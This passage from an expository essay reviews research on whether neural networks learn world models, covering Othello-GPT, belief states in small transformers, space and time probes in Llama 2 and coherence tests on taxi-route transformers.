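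Some of those other ways may not use the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough to predict them. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. Yet editing the network's internal board after move 30 still changed the predicted moves as expected, leaving 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

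### Does a board built from local rules count as a world model?

It counts in the decodable and used senses, which do not depend on how the network works out the board. Some people think a world model requires more. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a sceptic's comparison with a climate model. A suitable classifier could locate a jet stream in the climate model's numbers, even though no variable represents one, but we would not say the climate model understands jet streams.

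Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT's board is linearly readable, that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that edits to the board change the moves. The closeness of neighbouring squares is the weakest evidence, because Li and colleagues found a fainter version of it in an untrained network, and Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether Othello-GPT uses it. The edits are much better evidence but not conclusive, since moving the jet stream in a climate model would also change the forecast. A more important difference from the climate model is that Othello-GPT has a separate direction for each square. Experimenters can change one square without changing the others, and neurons in later layers respond to particular combinations of squares. The network therefore uses the board in its computation, rather than the board being a pattern that only an observer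 picks out.

A different objection is that thousands of local rules are too untidy to be a model. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. On this account, to understand something, a system must have an internal model that captures real regularities more compactly than a list of cases would, and must be able to predict from it. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but have a "fractured understanding", made of fragments that are each reliable only in a limited range. This description fits Othello-GPT well. Its few thousand rules are far more compact than a list of possible games, but much less compact than the short program a person would write to track the board.

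The local rules matter more for coherence. The A4 rule depends on the latest move, so two routes to the same position can trigger different mistakes. If later layers don't correct these mistakes, the network will treat the same position as two different ones. It could do this and still make very few illegal moves, as in cumulative Connect-4. Vafa and colleagues have since tested Othello networks directly, using forced detours to test coherence and new tasks to test transfer.

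### Tracking a state that the text leaves uncertain

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but some texts leave their source uncertain, as in the example of the hidden switch. An ideal predictor of such texts needs a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers.

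One of their examples is a source that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle forever. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who knows the cycle but not the source's current position in it at first gives each state a probability of 1/3.

Now the observer sees a 1, so the source cannot have been about to print 0. If it was about to print 1, a 1 was certain, which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. If it was about to print a random digit, a 1 had probability 1/2, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each contribution by their total, 1/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The source has since moved on one step, so the observer now gives probability 2/3 to the next digit being random and 1/3 to it being a fixed 0. Repeating the calculation gives the other rows of the table.

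| Digits seen | Next is 0 by rule | Next is 1 by rule | Next is random | Total probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The general rule, known as Bayesian updating, is:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tᵢⱼ(x) / P(x)

Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, and b′(j) is the new probability of state j. Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that a source in state i prints x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the total probability of x under the old beliefs.

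After 1, 0 and after 0, 1, the observer gives the next digit the same probabilities but has quite different belief states. If the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network that merged the two histories would still predict the third digit as well as the ideal observer. But if that digit were 0, the network could do no better than chance on the fourth, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the ideal observer would have no loss.

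Training on whole sequences can reward distinctions that are useless for predicting the next token, because the loss includes a term for every position and later positions draw on activations from earlier ones through attention. When a prediction late in the sequence is poor, training also adjusts the earlier computation that fed into it. A recurrent network carries everything it retains in one running state, so it can reach the lowest possible loss only if that state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less clear, because a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so they had to test it by experiment.

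### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with a residual stream of 64 numbers at each position. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three kinds of token. Each belief state is three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The ideal observer's points form a fractal, a shape that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the ideal observer's probabilities, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

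Such a detailed match is unlikely to be an accident, and the controls support this. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A map fitted on a fifth of the data still produced the fractal when tested on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle.

The Mess3 result does not show that a network keeps distinctions that matter only for later tokens, because different beliefs in Mess3 already lead to different next-token probabilities. Another source, RRXOR, can be used to test this. It prints two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and repeats. An ideal observer of RRXOR can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit.

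Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of these belief states with the distances between the true belief states, and separately with the distances between next-digit probabilities. R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) was 0.95 for the belief states and 0.31 for the next-digit probabilities. A better match with the belief states was to be expected, because the researchers had fitted the linear map to them. But a map cannot recover distinctions that the activations have lost, so the network appears to have kept differences that affect only later digits.

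Shai and colleagues found the whole RRXOR pattern in the combined activations of all layers, but not in any single layer. Combining the layers also gave the linear map more numbers to work with. The final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, and in this network it did. In Mess3, where the distinctions do affect the next token, they remained readable in the final layer.

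A transformer can reach low loss without storing beliefs in this form. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Their result therefore describes what training produced in these networks. The sources had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. For a realistic board game or for natural language, the full set of probabilities would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could store only a compressed version.

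### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested the idea on text that resembles ordinary English. The teacher, an existing language model called Gemma-2-2B, generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. During generation, Jerpelea steered the teacher by adding one of eight fixed vectors to its activations. The vectors corresponded to unrelated features, and each slightly changed the teacher's word probabilities.

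The choice of vector was the hidden variable, and Jerpelea arranged its eight options in a ring. At each token, the variable stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so it stayed in each state for about 20 tokens on average. A new transformer with 110 million parameters, the student, then trained on the documents without labels or access to the teacher.

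Jerpelea computed the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the variable moved and what the teacher's word probabilities were under each vector. This observer could identify the current state only 76 per cent of the time. A linear map from the activations in the student's best layer identified it 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The map's R² with the ideal observer's beliefs was 0.49.

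The student could achieve much of this score by recognising the current state from the words that state favoured. Jerpelea trained a control student on text in which the variable used the same eight vectors and changed equally often, but could jump to any other state. The control could also recognise states from their words, and on the original documents its R² was 0.41 and its accuracy 52 per cent. The main student's R² was 0.08 higher, and only this difference suggests that it had learned how the variable moves around the ring. In support of this reading, the two students performed equally well before the variable first changed in a document, when knowing the ring is no help.

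Jerpelea also asked whether the student represented the states themselves as a ring. Averaging the activations for each state gave eight points, which at first formed a ring in the right order. But the state before a change is always a neighbour, so traces of that earlier state in the activations could have produced the ring on their own. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A search across all planes still found a circle, which accounted for 38 per cent of the variation among the points. The true order fitted this circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but it did not fit unusually well for the control students.

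The experiment shows that belief-like information can emerge even when a hidden variable only weakly influences realistic text, providing about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token. However, it covers only one ring and one set of vectors, and the student's readout fell well short of the ideal. The belief states can be decoded, but neither Jerpelea nor Shai and colleagues edited them to see whether the predictions changed to match. Unlike for the Othello board, then, there is no direct evidence yet that the networks use these states.

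## What do the maps and timelines found inside language models show?

Researchers can compare what a model learns from ordinary text with the coordinates of places and the dates of events, though they have no board to check after every move. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for these coordinates and dates in the activations of the base Llama 2 models, an open family from Meta that is now several generations old.

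Three of their six datasets covered places, with about 40,000 around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. The other three gave the death years of 37,500 historical figures, the release dates of 31,000 songs, films and books, and the publication dates of 28,000 newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through the model, recorded the residual stream at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or date from that recording. They then tested the probe on entries left out of its training.

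For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe's R² was 0.91 for world places, 0.84 for years of death and 0.89 for release dates, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. When plotted, the predicted world coordinates formed a recognisable map. Probes with an extra layer did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They did not claim to have found a complete world model, because a map of fixed positions does not show how the world changes.

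### A probe could build the map from country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most obvious alternative explanation. Suppose a model's activations have a separate direction for each country, which records only whether a place is in that country. A probe could add these directions together, weighting each by the country's latitude, and so put every place at the centre of its country. The activations would contain no information about where the countries are, because the probe would have learned that from the coordinates in its own training data.

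To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld all the places in one country from the probe's training and then asked it to locate them. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 0.5. The error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model has its own geography, because labels for larger regions could produce the same result. When they withheld a whole New York borough, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, not much better than guessing.

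### Word associations without a language model

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this information is available without a language model. Barenholtz replaced the model with a static embedding, a table that gives each word one fixed vector, computed from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. For example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name.

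Such a table can contain geography because places in the same region share languages, institutions, weather and neighbours, so their names appear near similar words. For example, Barenholtz found that the vectors of eastern place names tend to be closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", western names to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern names to "dengue".

On Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets of places and historical figures, probes on static embeddings reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 0.87 and 0.78. Word associations alone therefore account for about half of the variation, but the language model's representations account for considerably more.

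Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two people or places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used static vectors for Wikipedia articles, each of which is about one person or place. Where such vectors existed, their R² was 0.79 for coordinates, compared with about 0.89 for Llama 2, and 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.82. This baseline has an unfair advantage because it starts with the right article, while Llama 2 has to identify the person or place from the name. It also learned from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. But it shows that fixed associations can produce most of the probe's score once the person or place is identified.

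### Sorting into countries and ordering within them

A predictor needs little more than coarse information to get a high R² on these datasets. About 96 per cent of the variation in coordinates is between countries, so a predictor that gave every place its country's average position would score higher than Llama 2. The dates of death span nearly 2,800 years, so predicting them from the century alone would give an R² of almost 1.

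A map should also put places in the right order within a country, and a timeline should do the same for people within a century. Barenholtz tested this by correlating predictions with true values after subtracting each country's or century's average. Within countries, the correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama 2, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe, one of the static embeddings. Within centuries, the correlation was at most 0.14 for every model and embedding. Llama 2's advantage in R² therefore came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

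However, a probe trained on the whole world can reduce its error most by getting the country right, so it may miss finer information in the activations. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that country labels could predict linearly, and trained new probes on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what the averaged word vectors could predict. Llama 2's activations therefore seem to contain more detailed geographic information than the original probes found, and averaged word vectors explain only part of it. The article vectors might explain more, but they were much less precise than Llama 2. Half of Llama 2's predictions were within about 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors.

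The same procedure did not reveal a detailed timeline of deaths, since the correlation within centuries was only 0.13. The release dates are better evidence for a timeline. They all fall between 1950 and 2020, so sorting by century could not produce an R² of 0.79 to 0.89. Barenholtz did not test static embeddings on the release dates, and vocabulary typical of each decade might account for some of that R².

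Probes were much less accurate on withheld continents than on withheld countries. When Barenholtz withheld a continent from training, every probe did worse overall than simply guessing the average position for every place. With the Americas missing, half of the longitudes predicted from Llama 2 were wrong by more than 150 degrees. A probe trained without France still has nearby places in Spain and Germany in its training data, but one trained without the Americas has no comparable neighbours because the other continents are across an ocean.

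### How much the names give away

Some names contain their own location, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much a probe's score owes to such clues. Garg counted every run of two to four characters in each name and trained several kinds of predictor on the counts. The result is the floor, the score available from spelling alone. The ceiling is the highest score that the full input allows, which Garg set to 1 because it could not be estimated here. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share that a probe recovers is:

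U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For world places and the largest Llama 2 model, this is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77.

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Probe R², 7B / 70B model | Headroom recovered, 7B / 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
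| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

For world and US places, spelling alone yields half to two-thirds of the probes' raw score. But the probes close 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between the spelling-only score and a perfect one, so the models add a good deal of knowledge that is not in the names. There is no such evidence for New York City, where the larger model's score is within the spelling-only score's margin of error and the smaller model's is below it. The probes may therefore have relied on borough names and street numbers.

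Among the dates, the share of headroom recovered is highest for those of songs, films and books. Their floor may be so low because no creator's works appear in both the training and the test data, so spelling clues from one artist's titles don't help with another's. All the percentages are approximate. The positive shares are too low if the true ceiling is below 1, but a better spelling-based predictor would raise the floor and reduce them.

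Garg's result partly supports the original finding. It shows that the models contain information about where places are beyond what the names reveal, but not whether they store it as a map or as associations. By the same formula, Barenholtz's article vectors would recover nearly half of the headroom for world places, although they cover a somewhat easier set of places. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is stronger. Garg's baseline for that model recorded who had placed each disc but ignored the flips, and the "mine"/"yours" probe still recovered 92 per cent of the headroom.

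### Why word statistics contain circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation of how such structure arises. It starts from a score for how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(i, j) = ln [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

If two words each appear in 1 per cent of passages, they would appear together by chance in 0.01 per cent. If they appear together in 0.04 per cent, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. Common static embedding methods produce vectors whose inner products approximate these scores.

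Suppose the score for two words depends only on the distance between the things they name. For the four seasons, the score might be 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Unit vectors pointing north, east, south and west have these inner products, so the seasons lie in order around a circle, although the method's only input was a table of scores.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the scores depend only on distance, the main directions of variation among the vectors are waves along the calendar, the timeline or the map, and the slowest waves are the largest. The months form a loop, and the years form an open curve. A linear probe can reconstruct a position by adding up several waves, and using more of them reduces its error. The predicted shapes closely match those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations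 of language models. The curvature might help explain why probes fail on missing continents, since a direction that tracks longitude in one region may not do so in another.

The circle of months does not depend on sentences that mention two months together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the scores between pairs of months, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The use of many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", varies with the season, and each month's associations with those words were enough to place it on the circle.

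This result blurs the distinction between "superficial statistics" and "a representation of the world". The statistics are circular because the year is, which supports Sutskever's argument that text is a trace of whatever produced it. But a method that only counts pairs of words can find the circle, so a circle or a map in a language model is not evidence that the model does anything more sophisticated than that. The theory also leaves out how language models use context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

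Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered chronological order without training a probe. They used commercial models that turn a whole text into a vector, and defined a time axis by subtracting the vectors of early texts from those of late ones. This makes it less likely that such timelines come from training a probe. But vocabulary also changes over time, so the axis may reflect word choice, and they did not intervene to test whether a model uses it.

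### Does changing the map change the answers?

Researchers have to intervene in a language model to learn whether it uses the information that a probe reads, because static embeddings cannot show this. In the smallest Llama 2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activation tracked release dates. Fixing that activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted when completing sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". Setting another neuron to zero made the model much worse at predicting "Europe" at the end of a phrase about Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes.

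Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found a curve in the same model's activations that represents time and separates the decades. Moving the activations along this curve shifted the release years the model gave for songs, films and books towards a chosen year.

These edits changed the model's answers about dates, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found an effect on grammar. It identified a single direction for the year in OLMo2-7B, an open model, and replaced its value with the value from a prompt about a different year. The model's choice of verb tense shifted to match. This is better evidence that the model uses the variable, because the edit affected something that depends on the year rather than just the model's answer about the year.

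The evidence for geography is weaker. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the activations of two small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, as they processed city names. Moving the activations away from those that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates made the models worse at naming its country, and moving them closer made the models better. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the improvement was much smaller than the harm. Almost any disturbance can make answers worse, so the improvement is the more informative result. Even so, the edit might have worked by strengthening a country label rather than by changing the model's representation of the city's location.

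Positions can also come from the prompt rather than from memory. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly, which is not surprising because the sentences state them. The representations also seemed to combine, since adding the vectors for "above" and "right" gave roughly the vector for "above and right". However, the cosine similarity between the sum and the actual vector was only about 0.39 in the full activations, and rose to 0.99 after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few main directions.

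They did intervene, adding the vector for a spatial relation just before the model answered a question about where an object was. They counted a success if the answer named that relation. This worked in 74 per cent of cases overall, including every case for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 of 100 for "behind". Because the edit came immediately before the answer, it may have made a word such as "above" more likely without moving the object in any internal scene.

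*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a more demanding test, in which a model follows a sequence of spatial instructions. When the experimenters replaced activations in the middle layers with those from a different spatial state, the model's answers shifted towards the path implied by that state. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5 per cent on this task and by 29 per cent on questions about orientation, while removing other features had almost no effect.

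### Which kind of world model is this?

Language models have a world model of places and dates in the decodable sense, at least at the scale of countries, centuries and, for recent works, decades. The probes also recovered some detail within countries, but no reliable map of New York City. The evidence that models use these representations is good for time and weaker for location.

None of these experiments tested coherence. Researchers could test it by asking a model for the distances and directions between many pairs of cities, describing each city in several ways, and checking whether all the answers fit on one map. A successful probe does not establish coherence. Vafa and colleagues found that a probe could read the current intersection from networks trained on taxi routes, even though the street maps implied by the networks' predictions were incoherent.

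The experiments did not test transfer either. Withholding a continent tests whether the probe generalises, not whether the language model extends new facts to nearby places. A suitable test would be to fine-tune a model on an invented fact about a few towns in one region, then check whether it applies the fact more readily to nearby towns than to distant ones in the same country.

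## Can a nearly perfect predictor have an incoherent map?

Cumulative Connect-4 shows that, in theory, a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues looked for the same failure in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, where they could check the models' behaviour against the street map.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

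The data came from a public record of taxi rides in early 2014, which gives the pick-up and drop-off points but not the routes. Vafa and colleagues therefore generated routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a link from one intersection to the next. Each training sequence names the origin and destination, lists the moves as compass directions, and ends with an end token. It does not name the intersections along the way or give coordinates.

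They made three training sets. The first had 2.9 million shortest paths between pick-up and drop-off points. The second had 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns, with the final intersection listed as the destination. The network trained on shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each. All three used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

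The networks did extremely well on the usual measures. Their most probable next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. When an origin and destination had not appeared together in training, 96 to 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

### Comparing two routes to one corner

To score **sequence compression**, Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that led to the same corner, such as north then east and east then north, and had the same final destination. For each pair, they sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one route. The pair passed only if the network gave every token in those continuations a probability above 0.01 after the other route.

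**Sequence distinction** compares routes to different corners. If corner A has a street going west and corner B does not, the network should allow "west" after a route to A but not after a route to B. Distinction recall is the share of such real differences that the network reproduces. Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the network's behaviour that are real.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
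|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The true map would score 1 on compression and distinction. The random-walk network almost always distinguished different corners, but in half of the cases it treated two routes to the same corner as if they led to different places. The other two networks did badly on every measure except the probe.

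Compression is a very strict test. Thirty continuations of 50 moves contain 1,500 tokens, so if disagreements were independent, a network that disagreed on only about one token in 2,200 would fail half of its pairs. When Vafa and colleagues compared just the next turn, the random-walk network passed every time. A score of 0.50 therefore means that small disagreements are common enough to matter over a whole journey, not that the network confuses half of Manhattan's corners.

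The scores also depend on the threshold. At 0.1, the random-walk network's compression score fell to 0.16. At one in a million, it rose to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11, because a network that accepts almost any turn treats all corners alike. At one in 10,000, the random-walk network did well on all three measures, with 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall. The other two networks scored below 0.5 on both distinction measures at every threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried.

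### Drawing the implied map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. For the random-walk network, they sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and gave them to an algorithm that keeps the intersections in their true positions and uses real streets wherever it can. When a route takes an impossible turn, the algorithm adds a false street in that direction, ending it where the route can then continue legally for the longest.

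The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. To test whether a network with the right map could produce these errors by occasionally writing down a wrong turn, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed a turn in 20 per cent of them, matching the share of the network's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so isolated slips could not explain the errors. The control did not test what would happen if a network lost track of its location and kept giving directions as if it were somewhere else.

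### Forcing a detour

A driver with a good map can recover from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks could do the same by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table gives the share of valid routes for each probability of a detour at each turn.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
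|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path network was fragile. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of such routes would include at least one. When the experimenters forced detours at that rate, about a third of the network's routes failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The random-walk network was much more robust. Even when the experimenters chose the legal turn it rated least likely at three-quarters of the turns, 51 per cent of its routes were valid.

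### Why was the random-walk network more robust?

The difference most likely comes from the variety of the training data. Prediction accuracy cannot explain it, because all three networks predicted legal turns almost perfectly on their own kind of route. A collection of shortest paths contains no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, so a network can reach a very low loss on it without learning how the streets connect away from those paths. The proof that exact prediction recovers the rules does not apply here, because the network predicts accurately only on its own kind of route.

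The datasets differed in size as well as variety, and the shortest-path network was much smaller than the random-walk network. The noisy-path network is a better comparison because it was the same size as the random-walk one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) lists training budgets of about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through the data for the noisy-path network and 4.7 billion in a single pass for the random-walk network, so the random-walk network's advantage didn't come from more training. But the random-walk network was trained on about three times as many different routes, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the kind of route from that of the number of distinct examples.

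The compression test may also wrongly penalise the noisy-path network. The route so far gives clues about which streets are slow in the current traffic, so an ideal predictor could correctly predict different continuations after two routes to the same corner. This objection doesn't apply to the detour test, where the network produced illegal turns or failed to arrive.

The same split appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random legal games (the "synthetic" network). The synthetic network scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. With random detours on 10 per cent of moves, 97 per cent of the synthetic network's games were valid, but only 5 per cent of the championship network's were.

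The synthetic result partly eases the worry that Othello-GPT's local rules would make it treat the same position differently after different games, since that almost never happened in this test. However, the test used only boards that came up in at least two of 1,000 random games, and these must mostly be early positions because random games soon diverge.

The Othello comparison is weaker evidence about variety because the two datasets differed so much in size. Yuan and Søgaard's versions contain 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 synthetic games, about 180 times as many.

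Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on either random chess games or games by people and chess engines. The networks trained on the larger datasets predicted legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. They then had an adversary play white against each network. At every turn, the adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. A network failed the game if it made an illegal move at any point.

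One network was trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games. When white played the legal move that the network rated most likely, the network made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games. Against the adversary, it did so in 97 per cent. When white played the legal move that the network rated least likely, the method used for the adversarial taxi detours, the network failed in only 52 per cent of games, fewer than when white moved at random. Surviving detours is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rules in every situation.

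A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess looked much sounder, failing in about 39 per cent of games against the same adversary. Those games began with openings from the training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started from 60 random legal moves instead, the failure rate rose to 86 per cent. The lower rate, which seems to contradict the taxi result, arose partly because play tended to stay near positions like those in training. Even from random starts, the network failed no more often than the random-game network had from openings in its own training data. Larger datasets helped consistently, but the benefit of random games depended on the training method and the test's starting positions.

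### Losing the place on a correct map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". Beckmann and colleagues have since looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map that it uses, so that conclusion is wrong as a description of what this network contains.

Averaging the network's activations at each intersection gave a direction representing that intersection. On new routes, these directions identified the current position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. The network also represented the streets, as probes trained to predict where each turn leads were correct for 89 per cent of legal turns at intersections left out of the probes' training.

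An intervention showed that the network uses these positions. Beckmann and colleagues placed the taxi one move from its destination, then edited the activations to put it at a different intersection, also one move away but requiring a different turn. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network predicted the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials. The network also had a separate "compass" that represented the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, over 99 per cent of turns were still legal, but the share of successful journeys to the most distant destinations fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

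The routes were so tangled because the network has to represent thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. On long journeys, the signal for the true position can weaken until another intersection's direction becomes the strongest, and the network then chooses turns for the wrong intersection. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar directions. The network also uses its recent positions to work out the current one, and it recovered the correct position within five moves in about two-thirds of cases. It makes an illegal turn when the wrong intersection has different exits, or when weaker signals from several wrong intersections add up.

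These failures happened mostly in situations that training had barely covered. The journeys used to reconstruct the map had a median length of 32 moves by the most direct legal route, compared with 9 in the training data. In Beckmann and colleagues' test journeys, positions at least 60 moves from the start with at least 20 still to go made up only 5 per cent of all positions but accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal turns.

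The compression scores have a similar explanation. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations identified the correct shared corner at the end of both routes. Beckmann and colleagues then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The network nearly always started from the right corner but became more likely to lose track of its position as the continuation grew longer.

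A high compression score can be just as misleading. Early in training, another random-walk network scored 0.40, although fewer than 2 per cent of its journeys avoided illegal turns. A network can pass the test on a pair of routes by making the same mistakes after both.

The shortest-path and noisy-path networks did much worse on these internal tests. For the shortest-path network, the averaged directions reliably identified only 13 per cent of intersections, and the probe for streets was right 24 per cent of the time. The results depend on the method of reading. When Beckmann and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on this network, it found the position 92 per cent of the time, close to the 91 per cent that Vafa and colleagues reported for their probe. But editing the network's position produced the expected turn in only 27 per cent of trials, compared with 82 to 87 per cent for the random-walk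 networks, which suggests that this information had much less influence on its turns.

The random-walk network has a decodable map and uses it, but not reliably enough for its behaviour to be fully coherent, since two routes to the same corner can lead to different continuations. Errors in tracking its position explain some of this incoherence, but perhaps not all. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69.

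Longer training on the same random walks also improved reliability. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower network and made six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary next-token prediction, 85 per cent of the network's routes were valid at a 75 per cent rate of random detours, up from 74 per cent in the original experiment. The paper reported a compression score of 0.65, but Beckmann and colleagues got 0.52 for the released network with the original code, the same as for the larger one. Navigation therefore improved without a clear gain in compression.

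### Testing coherence in language models

The taxi model was trained only on routes, whereas large language models are trained on maps, guidebooks and arguments about traffic. Vafa and colleagues tried their tests on general language models once, using puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. If two lists of statements allow the same arrangements, a coherent model should accept the same further statements after both.

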